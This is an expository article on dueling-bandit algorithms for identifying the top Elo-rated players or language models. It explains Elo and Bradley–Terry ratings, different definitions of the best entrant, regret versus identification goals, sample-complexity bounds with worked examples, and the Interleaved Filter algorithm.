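# Dueling bandits for finding the top Elo-rated players and models

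## Elo ratings and the search for the best entrant

The Elo rating system gives each competitor in a pool a number, and the difference between two competitors' numbers predicts how often one will beat the other. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist, devised it for chess, and football's governing body, video-game makers and AI developers have since adopted it. A dueling bandit is an algorithm that picks two entrants from a pool, learns only which one won, and uses the results so far to pick the next two. It is usually used to find the best entrant with fewer comparisons than a full schedule of matches would take. This helps to identify the top entrants on a rating list when each comparison uses resources, such as computing time for a game between two Go programs or a person's attention for a judgement between two chatbot answers.

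"Entrant" means any player, program or model under comparison. Researchers on bandits say "arm" instead, after the lever of a slot machine.

### The win formula and the update

Take two entrants, and let D be the rating of one minus the rating of the other. The Elo formula for the first entrant's chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, while a lead of 100 points gives 64% and a lead of 200 gives 76%. A lead of 400 points gives 91%, or odds of ten to one, and *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, in the statistics magazine Chance, introduces the scale this way. The formula's divisor of 400 comes from an earlier chess convention. According to course notes from the University at Buffalo, *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player,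 under a rougher system that Kenneth Harkness devised in 1950. Elo kept the 200 points and had them represent a win chance of about 75%, which a divisor of 400 closely matches.

Elo predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1600 is therefore meaningful only relative to other ratings in the same pool.

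After a game, each player's rating moves by the surprise in the result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

Here S is the actual score, and K sets the largest possible change from one game. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* counts a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, so for chess players E is strictly an expected score. Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1500 beats one rated 1600. The winner's expected score was 1 / (1 + 10^0.25), or 0.36. The actual score was 0.64 higher, so the winner gains 32 × 0.64, or about 20.5 points. The loser drops by the same amount, which leaves the ratings at 1520.5 and 1579.5. If the favourite had won, each rating would have changed by only about 11.5 points. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023), a study of Elo ratings for language models, gives the usual chess values of K as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices.

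### The Bradley–Terry model underneath

The Elo formula is a rescaled version of the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every entrant a positive strength μ and sets the chance that entrant i beats entrant j at μi / (μi + μj). An entrant of strength 3 therefore beats one of strength 1 three times in four. It is easier to work with the logarithm of strength, θ = ln μ, because the win chance then depends on a difference:

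p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θi − θj)))

This is the logistic function of θi − θj. The Elo formula has the same shape with base 10 in place of e and a divisor of 400, and the two agree when

rating difference = (400 / ln 10) × (θi − θj) ≈ 173.7 × (θi − θj)

The strengths 3 and 1 differ by ln 3, about 1.10, on the logarithmic scale, which comes to 191 Elo points.

The Elo update also follows from this model. Let y be 1 if i won and 0 if i lost. The log-likelihood of that result, the logarithm of its probability under the model, is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p). The derivative of p with respect to θi is p(1 − p), so the derivative of the log-likelihood simplifies to y − p. To make the observed result more probable, we add η(y − p) to θi and subtract it from θj, where η is a small step size. Multiplying these changes by 173.7 gives the Elo update, with K = 173.7η.

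So Elo's rule is stochastic gradient ascent on the Bradley–Terry likelihood, with one small step per game. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, proves that this is exact only when the win curve is logistic. Elo's own book used the bell-curve version, for which the cancellation fails and the update only approximates a gradient step. Szczecinski does not think this matters much in practice, since a step based on a single game is already an approximation. Szczecinski also reports that steps η below 0.1 usually work well. K = 16 corresponds to η = 0.09, while the novice setting, K = 32, corresponds to 0.18, which makes ratings adjust faster but adds considerable noise.

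One can update Elo ratings after each game or fit them to all the results at once by maximum likelihood. The two methods can give different ratings for the same results. Suppose A and B both start at 1500, play two games and win one each, with K = 32. A finishes at about 1498.5 if it wins the first game and about 1501.5 if it loses the first. The second game counts slightly more because the ratings have changed by then. The maximum-likelihood fit rates A and B equally in either order.

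A three-point difference is negligible, but the order of results matters when entrants are close in strength. Boubdir and colleagues simulated 1,000 results between two models, shuffled them into many orders, and computed Elo ratings for each order, starting both models at 1400. When the better model won 60% of the time, it stayed clearly ahead. When it won close to 50%, the two ratings crossed repeatedly in a single run, and they settled on the right leader only when averaged over 100 or more orders.

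Whether to update ratings after each game or refit them to all past games depends on whether the entrants change. Chess players improve and decline, and a running update lets old results fade. A language model with frozen weights does not change, so the order of its matches carries no information and a refit makes full use of the data. If an entrant has never lost, though, the likelihood keeps rising as its strength goes to infinity, so the fit must be constrained. Refitting also takes more work per step as games accumulate, which is why *Learning to Identify Top Elo Ratings* (Yan, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses gradient steps in its bandit algorithm. Running ratings, however, can lag far behind entrants' actual strength. Szczecinski examined six years of FIFA's ranking of men's football teams and found that the vast majority of ratings had not yet converged.

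### Why developers rate learned systems by comparison

A Go program's games give only wins and losses, not an absolute score, and its win rate means little unless one knows whom it played. The problem is worst for a program that trains against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero did in 2017, because it wins about half of those games however strong it becomes. Rating the program against a fixed pool of older versions and rival programs shows its progress. Yan and colleagues link researchers' interest in rating agents to the successes of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, in Go in 2017 and in StarCraft in 2019.

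Comparing entrants is useful even in games that keep score. Atari video games, a standard test for learning agents, award points, but points in one game aren't comparable with points in another. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes its Elo baselines by counting the agent with the higher score on the same game as the winner of a match.

Language models raise a different difficulty because tasks such as writing a condolence letter have no answer key. People find it hard to score such a letter out of ten consistently, but fairly easy to say which of two they prefer. In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue, Broder and colleagues made the same point about search results, the taste of food and the attractiveness of products. Elo ratings turn such preferences into a single scale, and Chatbot Arena, the public site where visitors vote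 between two models' answers, brought that scale to language models.

A single rating per entrant can predict the results of pairings nobody has tried. A pool of 100 models contains 4,950 pairs but needs only 100 ratings. In November 2023, Boubdir and colleagues reported human preferences between open models on 400 prompts, leaving out ties. Flan-T5-xxl beat the smaller Flan-T5-xl in 64% of judgements and Dolly-v2-12b in 79%. The Elo formula converts those rates into leads of 100 and 230 points. Flan-T5-xl should therefore be rated 130 points above Dolly-v2-12b and beat it about 68% of the time, although the annotators did not judge that pairing. Dolly-v2-7b beat Dolly-v2-12b 51% to 49%, a lead of 7 points, but this could be due to chance, which alone moves a win rate by two or three percentage points with at most 400 judgements.

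The prediction for the untried pairing also assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds for the entrants. If people disliked Flan-T5-xl's style only when they saw it next to Dolly's, the 68% prediction would be wrong, and no number of other match-ups would reveal the error.

### The dueling-bandit problem

In the ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, chooses one at a time, and sees what it pays. In the dueling version the gambler chooses two machines and learns only which did better. Yue and colleagues set the problem up formally with two assumptions that most later work keeps: each comparison is independent of the others, and the chance that one given entrant beats another stays fixed. Those chances form a win matrix. Here is one for three entrants with true Elo ratings of 1600, 1500 and 1400:

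| Row's chance of beating column | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1600) | 50% | 64% | 76% |
| B (1500) | 36% | 50% | 64% |
| C (1400) | 24% | 36% | 50% |

The algorithm starts without any of these numbers. Each comparison gives it one bit, and it must choose the next pair using only the bits it has collected.

Suppose it has played every pair 50 times and the results happen to match the true rates exactly, so that A leads C by 38 wins to 12 and leads B by 32 to 18. A standard 95% confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality reaches 19 percentage points to either side of an observed rate after 50 games. A's win rate against C then lies somewhere between 57% and 95%, which rules out an even match, and C cannot be the best. A's rate against B lies between 45% and 83%, which does not. Uniform sampling, which chooses pairs at random with equal probability whatever the results so far, would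 go on spending two games in three on pairings that involve C. Adaptive sampling would turn to A against B. (An algorithm that looks at the results after every game has to use a somewhat wider interval, or it will sooner or later stop on a lucky streak.)

The number of games the method can save depends mainly on the rating gap between the best entrant and its nearest rival, because those two play the remaining games.

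### Three meanings of "best"

In the matrix above, A is the best entrant under several definitions from the dueling-bandit literature. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) surveys the main ones. A Condorcet winner beats every other entrant more than half the time. A Borda winner has the highest average win rate against the others, which is the same as having the best chance against a randomly drawn opponent. A Copeland winner beats the largest number of other entrants more than half the time. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, all three are the same entrant, because the strongest entrant has a higher win rate than anyone else against every common opponent.

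They come apart when the model fails. Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, give an extreme case, which shrinks to three entrants as follows:

| | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Average win rate | Entrants beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 51% | 51% | 51% | 2 |
| Y | 49% | – | 100% | 74.5% | 1 |
| Z | 49% | 0% | – | 24.5% | 0 |

X beats every other entrant, so it is both the Condorcet winner and the Copeland winner. Y is the Borda winner by a wide margin. Jamieson and colleagues use the example of competing T-shirt designs and think Y should obviously win, because it loses narrowly to X and beats the rest by large margins. The argument for X is that more people choose it when offered the two side by side.

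A shift of two percentage points, which would take thousands of comparisons to detect, can also remove X's status as Condorcet winner. If Z beats X 51% of the time instead of 49%, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, so there is no Condorcet winner. Each entrant beats exactly one other, so all three are Copeland winners, and only the Borda criterion still picks a single entrant, Y as before. The Borda criterion has a weakness too, because its winner depends on who else has entered. If Z withdraws from the original contest, X becomes the Borda winner, 51% to 49%.

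*Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) points out that adding clones of an existing entrant can change which entrants are Copeland winners.

Adding a second copy of Z to the three-way cycle makes Y the sole Copeland winner. Y always beats Z, so it now beats two entrants, while each of the others beats only one.

Jamieson and colleagues found no Condorcet winner among the search-ranking functions in a Microsoft web-search dataset. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, report that in realistic search problems the chance of having one falls quickly as the number of entrants grows. They warn that an algorithm built to find a Condorcet winner may reach no decision if there is none, even after many comparisons. This is a problem because most dueling-bandit work assumes that a Condorcet winner exists, as *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling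 Bandits* (2026) notes, and some of it assumes a complete ordering of the entrants.

A refit of the Bradley–Terry model sets the strengths so that each entrant's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. If every pair meets equally often, the entrant with the most wins gets the highest rating, so the top-rated entrant is the Borda winner. With that even schedule, a refit on the X, Y and Z table puts Y about 120 points above X and predicts that X beats Y 33% of the time, when the true rate is 51%. But if X and Y meet more than about 25 times as often as either of them meets Z, the refit puts X on top. An adaptive algorithm makes the schedule uneven on purpose, so on a matrix like this one its choice of match-ups affects which entrant has the highest Elo rating. Some ratings can represent cycles, and they are covered later with MaxIn-Elo, the algorithm of Yan and colleagues.

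### Low regret or a reliable verdict

Once "best" is defined, a dueling bandit can pursue either of two goals. One is low regret, meaning little total quality lost by comparing entrants weaker than the best one. The other is fixed-confidence identification, which means sampling until the algorithm can name the best entrant with an error probability of at most a chosen δ, such as 5%.

Regret comes in a strong and a weak form, both of which go back to Yue and colleagues. In the matrix of A, B and C, the best entrant is A, whose margin over an even match is 0.14 against B, 0.26 against C and zero against itself. In a common version, the strong regret of a round is the average of A's margins against the two entrants compared, while the weak regret is the smaller margin. Comparing B with C gives a strong regret of 0.20 and a weak regret of 0.14. Comparing A with C gives 0.13 and zero. Only comparing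 A with itself gives zero strong regret, but that comparison provides no information, so an algorithm that minimises strong regret must eventually commit to its estimated best entrant and stop learning.

Identification algorithms are evaluated by their sample complexity, the number of comparisons they make before stopping. Every comparison counts equally, whether it is between the two best entrants or the two worst.

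Regret matters when a live service shows its candidates to users. Yue and colleagues' example is a search engine newly installed on a company's internal network, with several built-in ranking functions. The engine interleaves the results of two functions in one list and treats the user's clicks as a vote between them. Strong regret measures the harm to users' searches from each poor function included. If the service instead shows two complete answers side by side and the user can take the better one, weak regret is a closer measure of the harm. Chen and Frazier (2017) studied weak regret in *Dueling Bandits with Weak Regret*, motivated by online content recommendation.

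In an offline test, by contrast, no customer sees the answers being compared. A laboratory choosing which of twenty trained models to release pays its annotators the same to judge two bad answers as two good ones, so it cares only about the total cost and whether the final choice is right. Fixed-confidence identification fits this goal because it aims to use as few comparisons as possible while keeping the probability of a wrong choice below a set limit. If the budget is fixed in advance, the goal is instead to make that probability as small as the available comparisons allow.

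Identifying the best entrant and keeping regret low call for different sampling. Yue and colleagues observed that the most efficient earlier methods for finding a maximum from noisy comparisons do badly on regret because they compare pairs far from the top too often. Conversely, an algorithm could play A against C forever without incurring weak regret and never determine whether A beats B. *Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (Wang and Ding, 2026) presents an algorithm that uses the same identification routine for every goal. After running it, the algorithm stops if the goal is identification, keeps the presumed winner in one slot and tests challengers in the other if the goal is low weak regret, and mostly plays the winner against itself if the goal is low strong regret.

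Identifying the best entrant first and then committing to it often keeps regret low too. Suppose the service will make T comparisons in all and the algorithm commits to the wrong entrant with probability 1/T. A mistake adds at most 1 to the regret in each remaining round, so at most T in total. Mistakes therefore add at most 1 to the expected regret, and nearly all of it comes from the search. This argument requires knowing T in advance, and a live service may not know it.

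Yan and colleagues say they aim to identify the best player, but they bound and report cumulative regret. This is the sum, over all games, of the best player's true rating minus the average rating of the two who played. If B is rated 100 points below A, the best player, and C 200 points below A, a game between A and B adds 50 points of regret and a game between B and C adds 150. A low total shows that the algorithm spent its games on players near the top, but it does not give the probability that the player it finally names is the best.

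## How many comparisons theory says are needed

An algorithm that must name the best entrant with an error probability of at most δ needs a minimum amount of evidence, however it chooses match-ups. This minimum depends on δ and the win matrix, and is easiest to calculate for two entrants.

### One pair

Suppose A beats B with probability p, which is a little over one half. To rule out B as the better entrant, the algorithm has to rule out an even match, because that is the least unfavourable case for B. Each result is evidence on this point. A win for A is p/0.5 times as likely at A's true win rate as in an even match, and a loss is (1 − p)/0.5 times as likely. The average of the logarithms of these two ratios, weighted by how often each result occurs, is

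d(p, ½) = p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

The average evidence per game is the Kullback–Leibler divergence d(p, ½) of the true win rate p from one half. If A leads by 100 Elo points, a win for A adds 0.247 to the total evidence and a loss subtracts 0.329. A wins 64% of the games, so the total grows by only 0.040 per game on average. To hold the error probability to δ, the total has to reach roughly ln(1/δ), which is 3.0 for δ = 5%. Ordering two entrants therefore takes ln(1/δ) / d(p, ½) games to leading order.

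| Rating gap | Win chance of the better entrant | Evidence per game | Games at δ = 5% | Games at δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76.0% | 0.142 | 21 | 32 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 0.0398 | 75 | 116 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 0.0102 | 290 | 450 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 0.00165 | 1,800 | 2,800 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 0.000414 | 7,200 | 11,100 |

Halving the rating gap between two players quadruples the number of games needed to tell which is stronger. For small gaps, d(p, ½) is close to 2(p − ½)², and p − ½ is nearly proportional to the rating gap. At an error probability of δ = 5%, the number of games is therefore about 720,000 divided by the square of the gap in Elo points. Ranking two models 5 points apart takes about 29,000 votes. Lowering the error probability takes far fewer extra games than resolving a smaller gap. Cutting it from 5% to 1% adds only 54%.

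The algorithm needs 75 games for a 100-point gap because the size of the gap is not known in advance. A simple majority after that many games picks the better player more than 99% of the time. If one player were known to lead by exactly 100 points, the algorithm would only have to find out which one, by choosing between win rates of 64% and 36%. These are much easier to tell apart than 64% and 50%, so about 19 games would be enough.

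Not knowing the gap has a second, smaller cost. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2019), in *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking*, give a lower bound for ordering two entrants that grows as

(1/Δ²) × (ln(1/δ) + ln ln(1/Δ))

where Δ is p − ½. The double logarithm is the price of checking the results repeatedly. It rises very slowly, from 1.4 at a gap of 10 Elo points to 1.9 at a gap of 1 point. The bound leaves out constant factors, and the double-logarithm part holds for nearly all gap sizes rather than every one. The games in the table are thus a guide to how the cost scales, and a working algorithm at δ = 5% usually needs more of them.

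### Ruling out every loser

With more than two entrants, the algorithm has to rule out every entrant except the best. *Optimal Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (2016) characterises how many samples this takes for ordinary bandits and the best proportions in which to sample the arms. Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, derive a closed formula for dueling bandits that have a Condorcet winner.

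The argument compares the true win matrix with a false one. Pick any entrant m other than the Condorcet winner. Wherever m loses more than half the time, raise its win chance to just over one half and leave the rest of the matrix alone. In the altered matrix m is the Condorcet winner, so an algorithm that is reliable on both matrices must give different answers on them. It can do this only if its comparisons tell the matrices apart, which requires

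Σ N(m, n) × d(p(m, n), ½) ≥ ln(1/(4δ))

The sum runs over the opponents n that beat m, p(m, n) is m's chance of beating n, and N(m, n) is the expected number of comparisons between them. A comparison between two entrants counts only against the one that usually loses it, so evidence against one loser does nothing to rule out another. The cheapest plan is to give each loser the single opponent with the largest divergence, its most telling opponent. Adding up the losers gives the bound:

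expected comparisons ≥ ln(1/(4δ)) × Σ over losers m of 1 / (largest d(p(m, n), ½) among opponents n that beat m)

The numerator is smaller than the ln(1/δ) in the table above by a constant, ln 4 ≈ 1.39, which matters less as δ shrinks. The formula gives a lower bound on the number of comparisons, not a prediction. The sum has one term per loser, not one per pair.

### A worked example with three entrants

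Gharat and colleagues use a matrix in which entrant 1 beats entrant 2 with probability 0.63 and entrant 3 with probability 0.65, while entrant 2 beats entrant 3 with probability 0.60. Entrant 1 is the Condorcet winner. For δ = 1% the numerator is ln 25, or 3.22. Entrant 2 loses only to entrant 1, but the algorithm can rule out entrant 3 through either of the others:

| Loser | Opponent | Divergence | Comparisons needed | Total cost if entrant 1 costs 4 per answer and the others 1 |
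|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0342 | 94 | 471 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0457 | 70 | 352 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.0201 | 160 | 320 |

If all comparisons cost the same, the best plan uses the first two rows. It needs about 165 comparisons, with 57% between entrants 1 and 2, 43% between entrants 1 and 3, and none between entrants 2 and 3.

Uniform sampling divides its comparisons equally among the three pairs. Entrant 3 is easy to rule out because it loses to both of the others, and both sets of results count against it. Entrant 2 is harder to rule out because only its games with entrant 1 count against it. Uniform sampling needs 94 of those games, so it must make about 280 comparisons in all, 70% more than the best plan.

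The best plan changes if entrant 1 is a large model that costs four times as much to query as the others. A comparison that involves entrant 1 then costs 5 units, and one between entrants 2 and 3 costs 2. Entrant 2 still has to face entrant 1, because only entrant 1 beats it. But for entrant 3, 160 comparisons with entrant 2 now cost less than 70 with entrant 1. The new plan uses 254 comparisons, 37% between entrants 1 and 2 and 63% between entrants 2 and 3.

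The new plan lowers the total cost from 823 units to 790, a saving of only 4%, even though it is completely different from the old one. Switching becomes worthwhile when entrant 1 costs about 3.5 times as much as the others, and the saving grows as that ratio rises. At a ratio of 19, the highest that Gharat and colleagues tested, the old plan would cost about 3,290 units and the new one about 2,200.

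### When only a Condorcet winner exists

The formula gives the number of comparisons needed when the most informative opponent for each loser is already known. In practice, an algorithm has to find those opponents, and how hard that is depends on what it can assume about the win matrix.

The table of X, Y and Z in the first section shows why it can be worth searching for an opponent that clearly beats Z. X beats Z only 51% of the time, so ruling out Z through X would take about 15,000 games at δ = 5%. Y always beats Z, so four or five games against Y are enough. But Z's results against X don't show that Y beats Z, so an algorithm that assumes only a Condorcet winner has to try Z against different opponents until it finds a clear defeat.

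*The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* gives the number of comparisons needed to find an entrant that beats a given loser. If s of the K entrants beat the loser by a margin of at least Δ, the search takes on the order of K/(sΔ²) comparisons, because the algorithm has to try about K/s opponents and each trial takes about 1/Δ² comparisons. In a pool of 100, that means about two trials on average if half the pool beats the loser clearly, and about a hundred if only one entrant does. Confirming the result with an error probability of at most δ then takes about ln(1/δ)/Δ² more comparisons.

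An algorithm can also skip the search and compare the presumed winner with everyone directly. The number of comparisons this takes is ln(1/δ) divided by the square of the winner's margin over each loser, summed over all losers. The paper proves that the number of comparisons needed is the smaller of the two routes' totals, up to logarithmic factors. If the winner beats everyone by a good margin, the direct route takes a number of comparisons proportional to K, the number of entrants. In 2015, Jamieson and colleagues wrote that the best known guarantees for finding a Condorcet winner grew at least as fast as K².

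A smaller δ makes it more worthwhile to search longer for opponents that beat the loser by a wider margin. The number of comparisons needed to confirm each defeat rises with ln(1/δ), while most of the comparisons needed for the search do not.

The average number of comparisons can be lower than a limit that holds in nearly every run. An algorithm can search quickly, accept a moderate chance of picking a poor opponent, and start again if the final check fails. Restarts are rare enough to add little to the average, but a limit that holds in all but a fraction δ of runs has to allow for them. The paper shows that this limit can be up to K times the average, which matters to a laboratory that has to fix its annotation budget in advance.

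### What an ordering buys

Strong stochastic transitivity assumes that the entrants have a true order, and that if i ranks above j and j above k, then i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. No opponent can then beat a loser more clearly than the best entrant does, so there is no need to search for one. Comparing each loser with the best entrant is optimal up to logarithmic factors. A true order alone doesn't guarantee this, because the second-best entrant might still beat the fifth-best by more than the best does.

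Every rating model of the Elo type satisfies strong transitivity. Most also satisfy the stochastic triangle inequality, which prevents the margin of i over k from exceeding the margin of i over j plus that of j over k. Ren, Liu and Shroff (2020), in *The Sample Complexity of Best-k Items Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, use the two conditions to study the search for the top k entrants. They measure the gap Δ of each entrant in the top k against the entrant ranked k + 1, and that of each entrant outside it against the entrant ranked k. Their lower bound is of the order of

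ln(1/δ) × Σ over all entrants of 1/Δ²

plus a double-logarithm term for the gap at the boundary. They also give an algorithm whose cost comes within a factor of about ln n of this, where n is the number of entrants.

The number of games needed to find the top k models depends on how hard it is to separate them from the rest, not on their order within the top k. Suppose the first and second models are 5 Elo points apart, while the third leads the fourth by 100. Finding the best model takes about 29,000 games between the first two, but finding the top three requires no games between them. Choosing a shortlist for closer testing can therefore take far fewer games than finding the best model.

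Ren and colleagues proved the lower bound under narrower conditions than the algorithm needs. Their proof applies to Thurstone's model, which is similar to Bradley–Terry but uses a normal distribution, and requires δ below 1%. It also assumes that the best entrant beats the worst at most 76% of the time, which limits the spread to about 200 Elo points. Goldberger and Rudi (2026) point out in *Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* that the algorithm could be further from optimal outside these conditions.

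A tolerance ε limits the number of comparisons needed when entrants are nearly tied. Ren and colleagues show that the worst-case number is of the order of n ln(k/δ)/ε² if an algorithm may return any k entrants as long as none of them loses to an excluded entrant with probability above ½ + ε. If ε is 0.029, the margin of a 20-point Elo lead, the algorithm does not need tens of thousands of games to separate two models 5 points apart, since either is acceptable.

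### When only Borda scores count

An algorithm can estimate an entrant's Borda score, its average win rate, by playing it against randomly drawn opponents and recording how often it wins. This turns the dueling problem into an ordinary bandit problem in which each entrant is an arm whose average reward is its Borda score.

Jamieson and colleagues prove that an algorithm with no knowledge of the matrix's structure cannot do much better. Any algorithm that finds the Borda winner with error at most δ must make at least

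(1/90) × ln(1/(2δ)) × Σ over losers of 1/(s₁ − sᵢ)²

comparisons on average, where s₁ is the winner's Borda score and sᵢ is the score of loser i. The theorem requires at least four entrants, δ of at most 15%, and win probabilities between 37.5% and 62.5%. The constant of 1/90 makes it useful for growth rates but not for budgets. Imagine twenty entrants, of which the best beats each of the others 60% of the time while the others are even with one another. At δ = 5%, the Borda bound is about 44 comparisons. Gharat and colleagues' bound for the Condorcet winner, which is the same entrant here, is about 1,500.

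Two entrants can differ clearly head to head but have nearly equal Borda scores. In an example from Ren and colleagues, every entrant beats everyone ranked below it two times in three. With 100 entrants, the best beats the second by a margin of 0.167 over an even match, and the inverse square of that margin is 36. But the two have identical win rates against the other 98, so their Borda scores differ by only 0.0034, whose inverse square is about 88,000, and an algorithm that uses only Borda scores would waste nearly all its games.

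Jamieson and colleagues found that the number of comparisons needed also depends on where the differences between entrants lie. They built two matrices with almost the same Borda gaps. The top two entrants differ against a single opponent in the first matrix, while in the second the difference is spread thinly over the whole field. An algorithm given the matrix in advance, with only the entrants' names scrambled, could find the winner in about n ln n comparisons for the first but would still need about n² for the second. Without that advance knowledge, both take about n². So the algorithm has to assume the structure from the start to save comparisons, because learning it along the way takes too many.

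### What a rating model buys

Bradley–Terry makes the strongest assumption, that one rating per entrant determines every pairwise win probability. In Goldberger and Rudi's lower bound for rating models, an algorithm must rule out false ratings that swap an entrant in the top k with one outside it. Changing either entrant's rating also changes their predicted results against everyone else, so every game involving either of them can be evidence against the swap.

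How much this saves depends on the schedule. Consider twenty models, where the best leads the second by 20 points and the other eighteen by 100. These are the leading costs at δ = 5%, in comparisons:

| Schedule | Assuming only a Condorcet winner | Assuming Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 344,000 | 36,000 |
| Best possible plan | 3,200 | 2,900 |

Under uniform sampling, only one comparison in 190 is between the top two, and without a rating model no other comparison helps to separate them. Bradley–Terry makes use of their games against the other eighteen, which cuts the cost to about a tenth. The best plan spends most of its comparisons on the top two directly, so the model saves it only about 10%. Good match-ups are worth more than the model in this example: they save a factor of about 100 without it and 13 with it. (The best plan requires knowing the ratings beforehand,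 so an actual algorithm would save less.)

Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, analyze an algorithm that plays each undecided entrant against random opponents and ranks by Borda score, with no assumptions about the matrix of win probabilities. They prove that even an algorithm that knows the data follow Bradley–Terry, or another model based on differences in strength, can improve on its number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor.

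This is because the dilution in the previous example cannot happen when the model holds and the ratings are close together. A stronger entrant also does better against common opponents, which raises its Borda score. In the first section's matrix of A, B and C, A's head-to-head margin over B is 0.14, and their Borda scores differ by 0.20.

The theorem has conditions:

- All win probabilities must lie between some minimum M and 1 − M, so that no result is close to certain.
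- The slope of the win curve must stay between two positive limits over that range, which holds for both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone.
- The algorithm must keep its error below δ, itself at most 15%, on every matrix that the model allows within the range.

The lower bound is then c × ln(1/(2δ)) times the sum of inverse squared Borda gaps. For Bradley–Terry, c is 0.164 when M is 3/8, which means the best and worst entrants are at most about 90 Elo points apart, and 0.07 when M is 1/4, which allows a spread of about 190 points. At a spread of 400 points, c falls to 0.005. The bound is therefore much less informative for a pool that runs from beginners to masters than for a cluster of similar models.

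Outside those conditions, a rating model can greatly reduce the number of comparisons needed. Heckel and colleagues describe a Bradley–Terry pool in which the gaps between neighbours grow until the stronger entrant always wins. A sorting-based algorithm can then find the best with on the order of n ln n comparisons. Their own algorithm needs on the order of n² ln n, because it uses random opponents to distinguish neighbouring Borda scores that differ by only 1/(n − 1).

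When some results are nearly certain, finding the best entrant can take fewer comparisons than the inverse-square rule implies. Ren and colleagues cite a three-entrant case in which the number needed grows with 1/Δ rather than 1/Δ². One matrix with this property has A beating B 51% of the time, A always beating C, and B beating C 99% of the time. Comparing A and B directly takes about 15,000 games. But B loses to C about once in a hundred games and A never does, and under strong transitivity that difference implies that A ranks above B. Around a thousand games against C would reveal it. The Bradley–Terry model does not allow this matrix, because an entrant that never loses would need an infinite rating, so the reduction comes from transitivity alone. An algorithm that assumed only a Condorcet winner would have to play A against B.

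## Algorithms that favour match-ups between strong entrants

The plans in the previous section that need the fewest comparisons mostly compare the best entrant with its closest rivals, but they require knowing the win matrix in advance. Algorithms that minimise regret reach a similar allocation without that knowledge. Comparing two weak entrants adds a lot of regret, so these algorithms drop weak entrants early and spend later rounds comparing strong ones.

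### Searching without a list of entrants

Yue and Joachims (2009), in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, consider a search engine whose ranking function has many adjustable weights. Every setting of the weights is a possible entrant, so there is no list of entrants to work through. Their algorithm keeps one current setting. In each round, it compares that setting on a user's query with a new one a short distance away in a random direction. If the new setting wins, the algorithm moves the current one a smaller step in that direction. Otherwise, it leaves the current setting unchanged.

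Yue and Joachims assume that a hidden, smooth quality function with a single peak determines the win chances. Total regret over T rounds then grows no faster than T^(3/4), so average regret per round shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/4). At that rate, halving it takes sixteen times as many comparisons. In simulations with 50 weights and well-chosen step sizes, average regret was between 0.30 and 0.76, depending on the quality function, compared with about 1 for a random setting. With a finite list of entrants, total regret can grow as slowly as the logarithm of T.

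### Interleaved Filter

For a finite list, Yue and colleagues designed Interleaved Filter, which works like a title defence against all comers at once:

1. Pick one entrant at random as the candidate.
2. Play the candidate against each remaining challenger in turn, one game each, and repeat.
3. After each game, put an interval of ±√(ln(TK²)/n) around the candidate's observed win rate against that challenger. Here n is the number of games the two have played, K the number of entrants and T the planned number of rounds.
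4. If the interval lies wholly above one half, drop the challenger. If it lies wholly below, drop the candidate, promote the challenger and start new records.

When no challengers remain, the algorithm compares the surviving candidate with itself until round T.

In the first section's matrix, A beats B 64% of the time and C 76% of the time. If T is 10,000, A is the first candidate and results follow the true rates, C drops out after about 170 games and B after about 580. The 100-point gap between A and B needed only 75 games in the previous section's table, at an error probability of 5%. Interleaved Filter needs more games because it aims for an error probability of 1 in 10,000 over the whole run and its intervals are wider than they need to be.

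Interleaved Filter plays the candidate against all the challengers in rotation, which limits the games wasted on a weak candidate. Suppose the candidate is C and one challenger is only 5 Elo points away from it. Determining which of the two is stronger could take about 29,000 games, and a knockout tournament that paired them would have to play those games. Under the rotation, C is also playing A, which removes C after about 170 games and so ends C's other matches too.

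When a challenger replaces the candidate, a second version of the algorithm also drops every other challenger that trails the old candidate at that moment, however narrowly. Strong transitivity justifies this, because a challenger that was really better than the new candidate would beat the old one at least as often as the new candidate does. Its record against the old candidate would then be very unlikely to be so much worse than the new candidate's.

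Yue and colleagues show that the number of candidates grows only with the logarithm of K. Even if the weakest of 20 entrants starts as the candidate and each successor is equally likely to be any of the stronger entrants, the algorithm goes through about 4.5 candidates on average. The expected regret of the pruned version is of the order of

(K/Δ) × ln T

where Δ is the best entrant's margin over the second best. No algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor across all the matrices it covers. The bound has Δ where the number of games has Δ², because each game against a close rival adds little regret. Halving the gap quadruples the games needed but only doubles the regret.

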